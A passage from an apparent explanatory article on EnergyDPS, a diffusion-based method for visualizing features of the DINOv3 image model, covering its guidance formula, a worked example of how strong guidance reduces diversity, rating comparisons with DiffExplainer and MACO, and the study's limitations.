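where $p(x)$ is the distribution of natural images, $s(x)$ is the activation and $\beta$ is the strength of the guidance. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each step of removing noise, the generator predicts the finished image, calculates how to raise its activation, and nudges the unfinished image in that direction.

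Sampling can give more variety than a search for the single most exciting image, but strong guidance removes that variety. Suppose 90 per cent of images have an activation of 1 and 10 per cent have an activation of 3. With a guidance strength of $\beta = 1$, about 45 per cent of samples come from the smaller group. With $\beta = 3$, about 98 per cent do.

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with DiffExplainer, which uses prompts, and with MACO on 100 features of the image model DINOv3. Each feature is a combination of neurons that a second network has separated out to make it more likely to represent one concept. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which also uses MACO, explains that MACO tries to keep the image natural by fixing the strength of each spatial frequency and adjusting only the phases.

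The researchers tuned the three generators to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models then rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. The human raters gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92, compared with 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. Both AI models also rated EnergyDPS highest.

This is good evidence that the images are easier to interpret, but not that they are diverse. Four near-duplicates could show a shared concept clearly, and Zhou and colleagues did not report how much the images in each set differed. They also did not report ratings for sets of real images, a baseline that had beaten synthetic images in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. They acknowledge that favouring natural images can hide unnatural patterns that the model responds to, and that EnergyDPS is slower and needs more memory than methods that optimise an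 image directly.
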